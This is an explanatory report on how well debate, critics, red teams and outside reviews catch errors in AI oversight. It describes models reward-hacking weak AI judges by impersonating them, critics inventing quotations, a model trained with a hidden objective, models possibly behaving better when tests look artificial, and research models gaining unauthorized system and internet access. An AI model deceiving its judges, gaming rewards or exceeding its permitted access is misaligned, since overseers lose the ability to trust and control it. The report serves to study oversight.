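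This creates an opportunity for reward hacking, in which a model learns to earn rewards without doing the task well. When the judge is an AI, this takes the form of judge hacking. For example, if a judge gives higher scores to confident language, training will encourage it whether or not the answers improve.

The 2018 debate proposal relied on an opponent to keep such tricks from working. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), by Arnesen, Rein and Michael, describes an early attempt to train debaters. The debaters argued over questions about stories, and the judge could see only quotations from the stories. They argued for assigned answers, so the experiment measured whether the judge improved, not whether a model learned to give better answers of its own.

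### Google DeepMind's experiment

A Google DeepMind team took up that question in August 2026, in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. The tasks were competition-style mathematics problems. Each round of training worked as follows:

1. The proposer, a model in the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, reasons privately and then writes a solution.
2. The critic, which is the same model with different instructions, reads the solution and writes a critique. In different runs, the limit was 50, 100 or 150 words.
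3. A weaker judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, reads the solution and the critique. It decides eight separate times whether the final answer is right.
4. The proposer's reward is the share of votes in its favor, and the critic's reward is the rest. If six votes favor the proposer, it gets 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25. Critiques over the word limit incur a penalty.
5. Training updates the shared model in both roles. The judge is frozen, meaning that it never changes.

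The judge could solve about 67% of the test problems on its own. The proposer started slightly below that level but soon passed it. The researchers used an answer key only to measure results, because a developer who had one for a real task wouldn't need a judge.

The study compared debate with two other ways of training the same model. In one, the judge read the solution without a critique. In the other, the answer key set the reward, which gave an approximate upper limit on what the judge-based methods could achieve.

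Without a critic, the proposer's rewards kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. The proposer learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or the critic. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments. The judge's responses also became more superficial and shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

With a critic, these tricks did not appear, although the proposer still took shortcuts and occasionally claimed a problem was flawed. The judge's verdicts matched the truth about as well late in training as early on, and the proposer's accuracy leveled off near its peak.

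### Why the judge's reliability matters more than two points

Peak accuracy on new problems was 74.7% with debate, 72.6% with the judge alone and 77.3% with the answer key. Debate therefore recovered about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the answer key:

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 45%

The percentage sounds more impressive than a gain of two points, and a small change in the results would shift it considerably. If the result with the answer key had been one point higher, the share would have been 37%, and if it had been one point lower, 57%. That result comes from a single training run, while the judge alone had three and debate had four. The researchers also warn that they treated repeated attempts at the same problem as independent, which makes their statistics look more certain than they are.

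Comparing peaks also leaves out debate's main advantage, which is that a developer who stopped training late would lose little accuracy. The researchers could find the peak of the judge-only run because they had the answer key. A developer without one would see the rewards still rising and might train well past the peak, ending up with a less accurate model. The fairest comparison for a real task is therefore accuracy at the point where a developer might stop, and debate's advantage there could be much more than two points.

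The researchers also tested a weaker judge, with its private reasoning turned off and its responses limited to fewer than 50 words. The judge-only method then failed even faster. Debate did better, and adding a rebuttal by the proposer raised accuracy further, close to what the normal judge had achieved with a single critique. A rebuttal gave the normal judge no advantage in preliminary tests, much as in the experiments by Elasky and colleagues. Rebuttals may help more when the judge can't check a critique itself.

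The researchers also told the proposer to give wrong answers. At first it did, but training brought its accuracy back to about the usual peak, because solving the problem was a better way to win. They call this a relatively mild test. A model that had learned to deceive during earlier training might not change so easily.

Debate also made training slower and more expensive. Only half of each batch trained the proposer's solutions, and the researchers had to cut the learning rate by three quarters to keep the two roles stable.

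### When the critic hacks the judge

Debate worked in this experiment only because the researchers limited the length of the critiques. In preliminary runs without a word limit, the critiques grew much longer, and the critic won on almost every problem because the judge was biased towards long arguments. The proposer's accuracy then collapsed, according to the team's post about *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. The researchers now think debate training will probably produce a hacked judge by default unless the designers restrict the players.

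The limits did not make the critic honest. Some instructions told it to confirm correct solutions, but its reward rose whenever the judge rejected one. It often conceded early in training but rarely by the end. It pointed out steps the proposer had skipped, but it also quibbled over wording, used capital letters and announced catastrophic flaws. With the weakened judge, it invented quotations from the proposer's solution.

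The designers accept some of this, because they would discard the critic after training and users would never see its critiques.

However, the word limit blocks long correct arguments as well as misleading ones. A critic can point out a wrong multiplication in 50 words, but it may need several hundred to explain a subtle gap in a proof. If the judge misses subtle errors as a result, training will reward those errors.

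Another test suggests that a critic can know more than the judge and still have trouble convincing it. The researchers trained critics with the answer key, using solutions from a frozen model. A critic rewarded for classifying solutions correctly learned to do it well, but one rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict improved only slowly. The judge may have changed its verdicts too rarely, or its verdicts may have been too erratic for the critic to learn from.

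### Why similar experiments gave different results

The DeepMind paper contrasts its results with an experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), who also trained debaters on mathematics with a weaker AI judge. The proposer's accuracy rose in that experiment too, but the critics exploited the judge with spurious critiques, and reward hacking got worse.

These two results can occur together because a judge can be bad at deciding individual cases and still reward the right behavior on average. Suppose a critic has become so persuasive that the judge accepts only 30% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones. This judge would be nearly useless for checking individual answers, since it rejects 70% of the correct ones. But the proposer still receives six times as much reward on average for a correct answer, so training can still improve the proposer. That incentive would disappear if the critic became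 persuasive enough to make the judge reject right and wrong answers equally often.

The DeepMind team thinks the difficulty of the problems partly explains the difference. The model that Wells and colleagues trained could already solve most of their problems, and the team believes Wells and colleagues limited its reasoning to 768 tokens (short pieces of text) for that reason. The judge also had little room to improve. When nearly all the solutions are right, a critic rewarded only for rejections can rarely win by finding real errors. If 95 of 100 solutions are correct, an honest critic can win at most five times.

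Easy problems can't be the whole explanation, because DeepMind's own critics defeated the judge on harder problems without a word limit. The word limit may matter as much as the difficulty. The experiments also used different models and training methods, so we can't tell from comparing them which factor was decisive.

Gould and colleagues (2026), at the research group Arcadia Alignment, studied this question without training any models. For each of 28 questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. They then used a weaker judge's scores to calculate which solutions would win if a proposer could submit the best of several attempts. This method, called best-of-N, imitates one effect of training by favoring whatever the judge scores highly.

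On programming problems, the solutions the judge rated highest were less accurate than average, a clear sign of judge hacking. Adding a critic reduced judge hacking on programming problems and formal proofs. On grid puzzles, the solutions the judge rated highest were about 20 points more accurate than average even without a critic. Rebuttals improved accuracy on programs and puzzles but reduced it on proofs.

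Choosing the most damaging critiques instead of ordinary ones made almost no further difference. This seems to conflict with DeepMind's preliminary finding that frozen critics worked no better than no critic. DeepMind concluded from that finding that the critic must learn alongside the proposer.

A likely reason is that best-of-N can only select from answers the model already tends to write. But over a long training run, a proposer can discover a new trick and use it on every problem, and a frozen critic can't adapt. The DeepMind team found that tricks for convincing a judge carried over to new problems more easily than mathematical skill did. The Arcadia Alignment researchers acknowledge that their method can't detect tricks that spread from one question to another. They also had too little data to rule out a small benefit from better critiques.

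One of their examples shows how little we can learn about the judge from a successful critique. The problem was to find the average number of random moves needed to visit every point of a network. In the simplest disputed case, a walker starts at a central point with two neighbors. The proposer's formula gave 6 moves. One critique failed to find a counterexample, and the judge gave the solution a 59% chance of being right. A stronger critique stated that the correct number was 4, and the judge's estimate fell to zero.

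The formula was wrong, but so was the critique. It takes one move to reach a neighbor, one to return and an average of three more to reach the other neighbor, for a total of 5. The judge, which had to answer in a single word, reached the right verdict by relying on a false correction. The same trust in a confidently stated calculation could have led it to reject a correct formula.

### What mathematics with known answers leaves untested

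An answer key lets researchers measure judge hacking, but it also limits the kind of task they can study. In both DeepMind's experiment and the mathematics tests by Elasky and colleagues, a solution counted as correct if its final answer matched the key, even if the reasoning was flawed. In one pilot debate, the proposer reached the right number by assuming without proof that a sequence was the best possible. The critic accepted the assumption, and the solution counted as correct. In a research argument, failing to question that step could be the most serious mistake.

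Grading by final answers can also make debate look less useful than it might be. A judge that spots a bad step still has to work out whether the final answer is right. In debate theory, the judge is supposed to settle a small dispute, but here it may have to solve most of the problem itself.

The answer key can also be wrong, so some of the judge's apparent errors may be correct verdicts. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal had AI models review BigCodeBench, a popular set of 1,140 programming tasks, and the first review flagged possible faults in 57% of them. One task described a range of dates as including both ends, so January 1 to January 10 should count as ten days, but the test required nine. In the researchers' earlier experiments with these tasks, judges who saw a debate endorsed 90% of the programs that failed the tests, compared with 30% when they saw only the program. The researchers traced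 this mostly to faulty tasks and tests.

The larger question is whether critics help when no short check can settle the dispute. Many useful critiques in these experiments contained a counterexample, such as an input that makes a program fail or a grid that breaks a proposed rule. A judge can't run a similar check on the objection that a research plan studies the wrong problem or ignores a likely confounding factor. The DeepMind team expects persuasive or flattering arguments to be harder to tell from sound ones in such cases.

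These experiments also assume that the critic tries to win. If the proposer and critic were both misaligned, they could cooperate to deceive the judge. The DeepMind team hopes to prevent this by starting with models that don't collude and training them in a way that doesn't reward collusion. Its mathematics experiment didn't test whether that would work.

For tasks without an answer key, the team suggests training smaller models with a weak judge and using a stronger model's verdicts in place of correct answers. This could show whether the weak judge's verdicts drift from the stronger model's. It would miss mistakes that both judges share, and a developer training the most capable model available would have no stronger model to use.

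## Does red-teaming change the decisions it tests?

A red team usually reports to people who already have a plan and may be free to ignore the team's findings, whereas a critic's objections go to a judge who has to rule on them. Red-teaming corrects a wrong decision only if the team finds a real flaw and the people in charge accept that it matters and change the plan.

The US raid that killed Osama bin Laden in 2011 shows why these steps need separate attention. The CIA's lead analysts were highly confident that he was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. A red team from the National Counterterrorism Center, another US agency, reviewed the evidence and was less confident. Its lowest estimate was about 40%. President Barack Obama treated the odds as roughly even but still ordered the raid, which found bin Laden in the compound.

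This red team would score zero in a count of overturned decisions, but cancelling the raid would have been a mistake. The team's doubts may still have been reasonable given the evidence. Obama evidently thought a 50-50 chance justified the risk, so a lower estimate didn't have to change his decision.

### Why red teams almost always find something

A large system has many ways to fail, and a red team can keep trying until it finds one. Suppose 1 in 1,000 attempts to make an AI system misbehave succeeds. A team that makes 100 attempts has about a 10% chance of at least one success, while a team that makes 5,000 has a 99.3% chance. The number of findings depends heavily on how long the team looked. Red teams also have a reason to report minor problems, since a client may think a team with no findings did a poor job.

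How strongly a red team's finding counts against a safety judgment depends on how much more often the team would find the same thing in unsafe systems than in safe ones. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a company has wrongly judged a system safe. If the red team would find some flaw in every unsafe system and in 99% of safe ones, finding a flaw raises that chance only to 20.2%. If the team instead finds a severe flaw of a kind it would find in 30% of unsafe systems and 2% of safe ones, the chance rises to 79%.

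### Searching for a planted objective

Researchers can test how well a red team searches by giving it a system with a known fault. In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective, then asked four teams that didn't know the objective to investigate the model.

The model's training included invented documents about flaws in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. It learned to exploit those flaws. For example, according to the documents, reward models gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate, so the model added chocolate to recipes where it didn't belong.

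Three of the four teams, which had access to the model's internal workings and training data, discovered the objective. The fourth could only interact with the model as an ordinary user would, and it failed.

With only four teams, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from 19% to 99%. All the teams examined the same altered model, so the exercise didn't measure how often auditors would report a hidden objective in a model that had none. It also didn't test whether the findings would change a decision, because no decision about releasing the model depended on them.

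Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, later cited this kind of exercise as evidence that it could detect dangerous goals in its real models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, thought Anthropic might be giving the results too much weight. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR found it unsurprising that auditors caught such broad, common and easily triggered behaviors, and considered the results weak evidence of whether they would catch rarer or more sophisticated ones.

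### Assigned and sincere dissent

After someone finds a flaw, other people must take it seriously for it to change the decision. Organizations sometimes appoint a devil's advocate to argue against the favored plan. In *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate. Participants knew that one kind privately agreed with the assigned position and that another disagreed with it, but they did not know what the third kind believed.

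People came up with more and better solutions when they faced the sincere dissenter than when they faced any of the three advocates. Even an advocate known to believe the assigned position was less effective, so the assignment itself seems to weaken the challenge.

An earlier experiment varied the dissenter's sincerity while keeping the arguments the same. Participants discussed how much compensation to award in a case with three other group members, whose contributions the researchers had scripted (Spirituality & Health, *How to Make the Best Decisions*, 2018). Two of them agreed with the participant that it should be low. In some groups the third argued for high compensation, either as a sincere opinion or because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate.

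Afterward, the participants listed their thoughts about the case. Nemeth and colleagues report that the devil's advocate mainly prompted people to think of more support for their original view. In the Behavioral Scientist interview *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth suggests that people can't really argue with someone who is pretending.

These experiments measured thoughts and solutions, not whether people gave up wrong decisions and kept right ones. Nemeth also says that even a dissenter who is wrong can free others to think for themselves. That could help a group that has settled on a bad plan, but also unsettle one that has a good plan.

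Assigned dissent can still be useful. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro gave 25 groups a complex planning task. Some groups used a devil's advocate, and others used dialectical inquiry, which sets a plan against a rival plan built on different assumptions. The devil's advocate groups produced better assumptions but took longer. The study compared two kinds of formal dissent, so it doesn't show how either compares with sincere dissent.

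Most red teams are also assigned to disagree. This may matter less when they can demonstrate a failure, such as a program crash, because the failure occurs whatever the tester believes. Sincerity probably matters more when they object on a matter of judgment, such as whether a company's tests are good enough to support its safety claim.

### Mutual critique in teams of AI agents

AI developers can also have AI agents check one another's work. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this makes a team as careful about safety as a single agent using the same model.

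In one task, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge cost $500, so they could afford to treat only 14 of the 100 test patients, although 28 had sepsis. The agents therefore had to choose between the safety and cost targets.

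In the basic team, a manager agent divided the work among eight coders. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of sepsis cases that the program caught was 59 percentage points lower with the team than with a single agent, so it missed 16 or 17 more of the 28 patients. The drop was about 35 points with Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but no more than about 5 points with two less capable models.

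The researchers then added reviewers, who had to approve each task before a coder could finish it. They tried a separate reviewer for each coder, coders who reviewed each other, and a manager who reviewed everyone. None of these arrangements reliably closed the gap. Telling reviewers to check the safety of the whole system didn't solve the problem either.

Naming a safety lead worked better. The manager made one coder responsible for the safety of the finished program and let that coder edit any file. This helped with most models, but the results were inconsistent with two. It worked most reliably when the manager also wrote a safety specification.

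To find out why, the researchers had another Claude model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the complete program, discovered harm to patients and tried to fix it. The table shows how much larger a share of sepsis cases each arrangement caught than the basic team, in percentage points, before and after accounting for these behaviors.

| Arrangement | Gain over basic team | Gain left after accounting for testing, discovery and attempted fixes |
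|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 3.9 |
| Group chat | 12.5 (not significant) | 3.2 |
| Safety lead | 26.4 | 6.4 |
| Safety document | 15.2 | 14.4 |
| Safety lead and document | 31.8 | 12.0 |

Most of the safety lead's benefit disappears in the last column, which suggests that the lead helped by getting agents to test the program, notice harm and act on it. Agents in the basic team were less likely to look for problems outside their own task, and more often ignored the ones they saw or left them to someone else. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility. The safety document seems instead to have made agents more cautious in their own parts of the program.

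This explanation is plausible but not proven. The researchers did not randomly assign the testing and fixing, and the model that labeled the transcripts had access to the outcome of each run. In a second task, building a news recommender, the same combination of lead and document was the most reliable, but diffusion of responsibility explained the gap less well. All the agents were Claude models.

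There is also no ground truth about the right balance between safety and cost. The researchers used the single agent's choice as their standard, so they measured whether a team's decision differed from that choice, not whether the decision was wrong.

### Outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic's risk reports estimate how likely its models are to contribute to a catastrophe and explain the reasoning, so an outside reviewer has a definite judgment to challenge. METR classifies its objections to these reports as minor, significant or critical. A critical objection would probably affect the report's main conclusion.

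The table covers the 2025 review and three METR reviews from 2026: *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, and *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Automated R&D means AI systems doing scientific research and development without people.

| Review date and subject | Effect of revisions on METR's objections | METR's view of the main conclusion |
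|---|---|---|
| October 2025, sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Significant objections fell from 6 to 3, minor ones from 17 to 9 | Agreed that the risk was low |
| March 2026, sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | 2 significant and 6 minor objections removed | Agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible |
| May 2026, automated R&D by Opus 4.6 | 1 significant and 1 minor objection removed | Agreed that the risk was very low, but found the report's evidence inadequate |
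| November 2026, automated R&D by models from July 2026 | Not applicable | Agreed that the risk was low, but thought the models might have crossed a warning threshold |

METR accepted the main conclusion every time, though it had many criticisms. These reviews would look like repeated failures for Anthropic if we counted objections, and useless if we counted overturned conclusions.

In the 2025 review, METR asked whether training had put pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure could teach a model to leave incriminating thoughts out of its reasoning, which would make the reasoning less useful for monitoring. Anthropic first replied that the pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. It also suggested steps to reduce the pressure on future models.

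The main dispute in March 2026 was about Anthropic's alignment assessment, a set of tests for harmful goals. METR thought the model might have recognized some tests as artificial and behaved better in them. It also pointed to minor misbehavior that the assessment had missed. Even after Anthropic revised the report, METR was still unsure of the claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide harmful goals.

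Private information from Anthropic led METR to drop or downgrade several of its objections. An objection can therefore disappear because the reviewer was mistaken, and not only because the developer fixed a flaw.

In May 2026, METR said it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had relied on the report alone. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests and months of people using Opus 4.6 without credible reports of it automating dangerous research. So the conclusion may have been right even though Anthropic had not adequately supported it.

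Opus 4.6 had been public for weeks when METR finished its first review of the model, and the 2025 report also covered models already in use. These reviews could have led Anthropic to restrict or withdraw a model, but they could not have changed the decision to release it.

### A survey that challenged only one side

Anthropic's evidence about automated research came mainly from surveying 16 employees on whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to the tools around it, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. At first, three said this was likely and two said it was already possible.

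Anthropic then contacted those five employees to clarify their answers and reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold. When METR reviewed the evidence, it learned that one of the five had never directly given the new answer. METR expected Anthropic to correct the report.

At least four of the five people Anthropic challenged changed their answers, a very high overturn rate. But Anthropic had questioned only the people whose answers suggested higher risk, so the follow-up could not have found whether any of the other 11 had misunderstood the question or been too optimistic. METR saw no sign that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, although it received only summaries of the conversations.

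The original choices were also too coarse. The lowest probability an employee could choose was "below 50%", so someone who thought the chance was 1% gave the same answer as someone who thought it was 49%. Even if every answer was sincere, the survey could not show that the risk was very low.

### Changes after incidents

In August 2026, OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run and tightened the limits on what models could reach from its research systems, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

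OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons for the new safeguards. One was an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in which OpenAI's systems gained access to outside computers during a cybersecurity test. The other was early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might meet the company's threshold for critical cyber capabilities. Because the two came together, we can't tell whether the warning about Astra would have been enough to prompt the safeguards without an actual failure.

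A second incident led to another pause. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1 after a research model gained limited internet access, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*. OpenAI now trains these models without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order.

In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to document their safety arguments before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. By November, OpenAI required a review before a model moved from research to use by staff, and another before public release. These reviews come early enough to change a decision, but OpenAI added them in response to failures, so they are not evidence that earlier reviews had worked.

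Outside scrutiny can also help before the reviewer has said anything. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorized access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. In August, while preparing transcripts for METR to review, staff noticed a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a later search of about 481 million transcripts, which found no other cases as serious.

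Reviews may change decisions, and not only documents, more often than these examples suggest. An incident is public and damaging, so a company has to respond. If a review persuades a company to fix a weakness before anything goes wrong, there may be no visible event to show that the review mattered.

### Why there is no overturn rate for red-teaming

No representative overturn rate exists for red-teaming or for outside reviews of AI safety conclusions. METR's agreement in four reviews isn't enough to estimate one, because all four concerned a single developer and some covered the same model. Anthropic also revised its reports in response to comments on earlier drafts. If a reviewer persuades a developer to change its conclusion before publication, the public may see only the reviewer's agreement with the new one.

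Publication bias could distort the evidence in either direction. Companies have more reason to publish reviews that support them, while red teams get more attention for exposing a dramatic failure than for reporting a routine test. Findings that managers quietly accepted or ignored may never become public.

A developer can also change the standard a finding has to meet. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* updated the company's thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the weapons threshold used to cover AI that could "significantly help" threat actors and now covers AI that can stand in for scarce human expertise. Evidence that would have met the old threshold may not meet the new one, though there may be good reasons for the change.

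Reviewers depend on developers for access, which gives them a reason to avoid serious disputes. Anthropic could veto publication of METR's two reviews from spring 2026 and of a short review in October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). It did not use the veto, and the reviewers say they did not change their conclusions during the publication process. But readers can't tell from the published reviews whether the possibility of a veto made anyone more cautious from the start.

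The terms have since changed. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's, and said that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. Better access helps reviewers more than the public, however. METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so readers can't check much of the evidence behind those conclusions. Anthropic said the aim was to keep confidential information from helping other developers advance faster.

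## How can an overseer tell whether challenge corrects errors?

An organization that relies on challenge to catch errors can measure its detection rate by mixing cases with known answers into its ordinary work. It can do this in five steps.

| Step | What it estimates |
|---|---|
| Record each judgment before the challenge begins | The overturn rate r, and the direction of each change |
| Insert wrong judgments with known right answers | The detection rate d |
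| Insert correct judgments too | The false overturn rate f |
| Choose at random which reviewers see the first conclusion | How much seeing it changes d and f |
| Carefully check a random sample of judgments that nobody challenged | The share of those judgments that are wrong |

Without the first step, an examiner who changes an answer after talking to a colleague leaves no trace of the disagreement.

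An overseer who tests reviewers only on faulty work can't see how often they reject correct work. In *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026), twelve AI models reviewed 114 pairs of computer-chip designs written as code. Each pair had a correct version and a faulty one, and the models saw one version at a time. Together they missed the fault in 59 of 1,368 judgments of faulty designs, and rejected the design in 325 of 1,368 judgments of correct ones. GPT-4.1 missed only 1.8% of the faults but rejected 58.8% of the correct designs.

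The reviewer's reasons are also worth recording. Llama 3.3 70B flagged 74% of the faulty designs but identified the fault in only 41%. For the other faulty designs it flagged, someone who acted on its objections would have tried to repair the wrong thing.

In the Dutch study of forensic casework, blind reviewers disagreed much more often than non-blind reviewers, but nobody knew who was right. Randomizing what reviewers see on inserted cases, where the right answer is known, would show whether the extra objections corrected errors or introduced them.

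The last step is to check for errors in judgments that nobody challenged. If an auditor checks 300 of these and finds 6 wrong, the estimated error rate is 2%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.7% to 4.3%. The auditor needs an advantage over the challengers, such as more time or better instruments, or the audit may miss the same errors.

For challenged judgments, an overseer who knows d and f can work back from the overturn rate to e, the share that were wrong:

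e = (r − f) / (d − f)

Suppose challenges overturn 70% of the wrong judgments and 5% of the correct ones in the inserted cases. If they overturn 18% of ordinary judgments, then an estimated 20% of ordinary judgments were wrong. This estimate holds only if ordinary cases are about as hard to judge as the inserted ones.

### Houston's blind tests

The Houston Forensic Science Center, which works mainly for the city's police, began inserting test cases in 2015. Its quality division, which is separate from the sections that examine evidence, invents a suspect and an offense, packages the evidence as the police would, and sends it through the police property room. Several officers let the division submit requests in their names. By 2018, the center aimed for tests to equal 5% of each section's monthly casework. The center's *Quality Manual* (2025) still includes the program.

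*Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* reports that analysts completed 901 test cases by the end of 2018, all satisfactorily, and recognized 51 of them as tests. A satisfactory result isn't always the right answer, because the laboratory accepts an inconclusive one if the evidence justifies it. Neuman and colleagues report that in 51 firearms tests completed by June 2021, examiners made no false matches or false exclusions, but 225 of 558 results (40%) were inconclusive when a definite answer existed. For items from different guns, the share was 74%. The laboratory deliberately included hard comparisons, so these rates may not reflect ordinary casework.

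Like the Dutch tests, these tests don't measure how much verification contributes, because a second examiner checks every comparison before the laboratory scores the result. To measure d, the laboratory would need to start some verifications from first conclusions it knew were wrong, then record what it finally reported.

Houston's firearms section also runs blind verifications. In eight of the first 40, the examiners reached different conclusions and discussed the evidence in a consultation. They resolved all eight disagreements, so none required a third examiner.

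The disagreement rate was therefore 20%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 9% to 36%. A consultation can end with either examiner's conclusion, and the laboratory did not report how often the first one changed, so the overturn rate is unknown. The disagreement rate could also be unrepresentative, because managers chose the cases, about one a month, and the second examiners knew they were doing a blind verification.

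The absence of conflicts doesn't show that the agreed answers were right, either. Neuman and colleagues describe a test case in which the first examiner found a comparison of two bullets inconclusive and the second declared a match. The two consulted and settled on inconclusive, but the same gun had fired both bullets. The firearms manager approved the decision because the bullets had stretched out of shape, and caution may well have been reasonable. Still, a record of only the final answer wouldn't show that the second examiner had first got it right.

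The supplies are affordable. Houston spent about $30,000 on them in 2018, nearly all of it on blood samples with known alcohol levels, and another $28,000 or so on commercial proficiency tests. The firearms tests needed no extra spending on supplies. Labor is a bigger commitment. Five people shared the work alongside other duties, and the laboratory suggests that a program needs at least two full-time staff.

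The small number of tests is a more serious limit. At one firearms test a month, a laboratory would need more than eight years to collect 100 results. An AI developer can run far more tests in less time if it has enough questions with reliable answers.

### What 200 inserted cases can show

Suppose an overseer inserts 100 wrong answers and 100 correct ones. The challenge corrects 70 of the wrong answers and overturns 5 of the correct ones. The estimate of d is then 70% (95% confidence interval about 60% to 79%), and the estimate of f is 5% (95% confidence interval about 2% to 11%).

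The next table applies these estimates to 1,000 ordinary judgments, first where 20% are wrong and then where 2% are.

| | 20% wrong at first | 2% wrong at first |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong before the challenge | 200 | 20 |
| Errors corrected | 140 | 14 |
| Correct judgments made wrong | 40 | 49 |
| Wrong after the challenge | 100 | 55 |
| Overturn rate | 18% | 6.3% |
| Net correction | 10% | −3.5% |

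The same challenge halves the number of errors in one setting and nearly triples it in the other. It introduces as many errors as it corrects when about 6.7% of first judgments are wrong.

Despite the wide intervals, 200 cases are enough to reach a decision in both settings. Where 20% of judgments are wrong, challenge leaves about 30 fewer errors per thousand judgments, even at the least favorable ends of both intervals. Where 2% are wrong, challenge at the most favorable ends corrects about 16 judgments per thousand and spoils about 16, so the best plausible outcome is no benefit. The test would be less conclusive for error shares in between, because challenge could break even at any share from about 2% to 16%.

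If 2% of first judgments are wrong, a challenge that overturns 70% of the wrong ones (d) must overturn fewer than about 1.4% of the correct ones (f) to fix more errors than it introduces. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 210 correct cases with none overturned. An overseer whose system is usually right should therefore insert more correct cases than wrong ones.

The objections could still help an overseer decide what to check next. Of the 63 judgments overturned in the second column, 14 (22%) had been wrong, compared with 2% of all judgments. A slower, more reliable check of those 63 could keep most of the 14 corrections and restore the 49 judgments that had been right.

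### When two checks miss the same errors

A second check helps only if it catches errors that the first one misses. If each check misses 30% of errors, the two together miss 9% when their misses are independent and 30% when they miss the same errors. Something close to the second case happened in Rhode Island, where one false match passed three checks.

Most pairs of checks probably fall somewhere in between. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula. If the checks have miss rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, then:

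share missed by both = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

When both miss rates are 30%, this comes to 9% + 21% × ρ. It is 9% if the correlation ρ is zero and 30% if ρ is 1.

Gorbett and colleagues tested whether it helps to pair AI models from different families. They had 15 models judge the same true and false statements, and read some of the verdicts with probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity. With one type of probe, this lowered the average correlation between paired models from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, that share rose slightly.

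The formula helps explain why the benefit was so small. For two checks that each miss 30% of errors, reducing the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 lowers the share that both miss from 16.6% to 14.5%. Reducing each check's miss rate from 30% to 27% would help about as much. An overseer may therefore gain more from a checker that misses fewer errors than from one of a different brand.

Judges on larger panels also tend to make the same errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine AI judges provided about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that ten judges are equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. An overseer can test for shared errors by giving every checker the same work with errors inserted and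 counting how many they all miss.

Independence matters for correct judgments too. The next table uses the earlier example of 20 errors in 1,000 judgments, with an assumed d of 70% and f of 5% for each check.

| When the overseer overturns a judgment | Errors corrected | Correct judgments made wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One check objects | 14 | 49 |
| Either of two independent checks objects | 18 | 96 |
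| Both independent checks object | 10 | 2 |
| Both checks object, but they always agree with each other | 14 | 49 |

Letting either check overturn a judgment catches more errors but also overturns many more correct judgments. Requiring both checks to object turns the net loss into a small gain, but only if they rarely object to the same correct judgment.

Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. The overseer gives both models two contradictory statements, for example that one number is larger than another and that it is smaller. If both models accept both statements, they must share an error. Suppose that in 100 such pairs, both models accept the false statement 10 times, and in 6 of those cases they also both accept the true one. The overseer can be sure of 6 shared errors. In the other 4 pairs, at least one model is consistently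 wrong, so the overseer can't tell the shared error from agreement on the truth. The method therefore gives a minimum count of shared errors, which could be far below the real number.

### Does oversight keep up with stronger systems?

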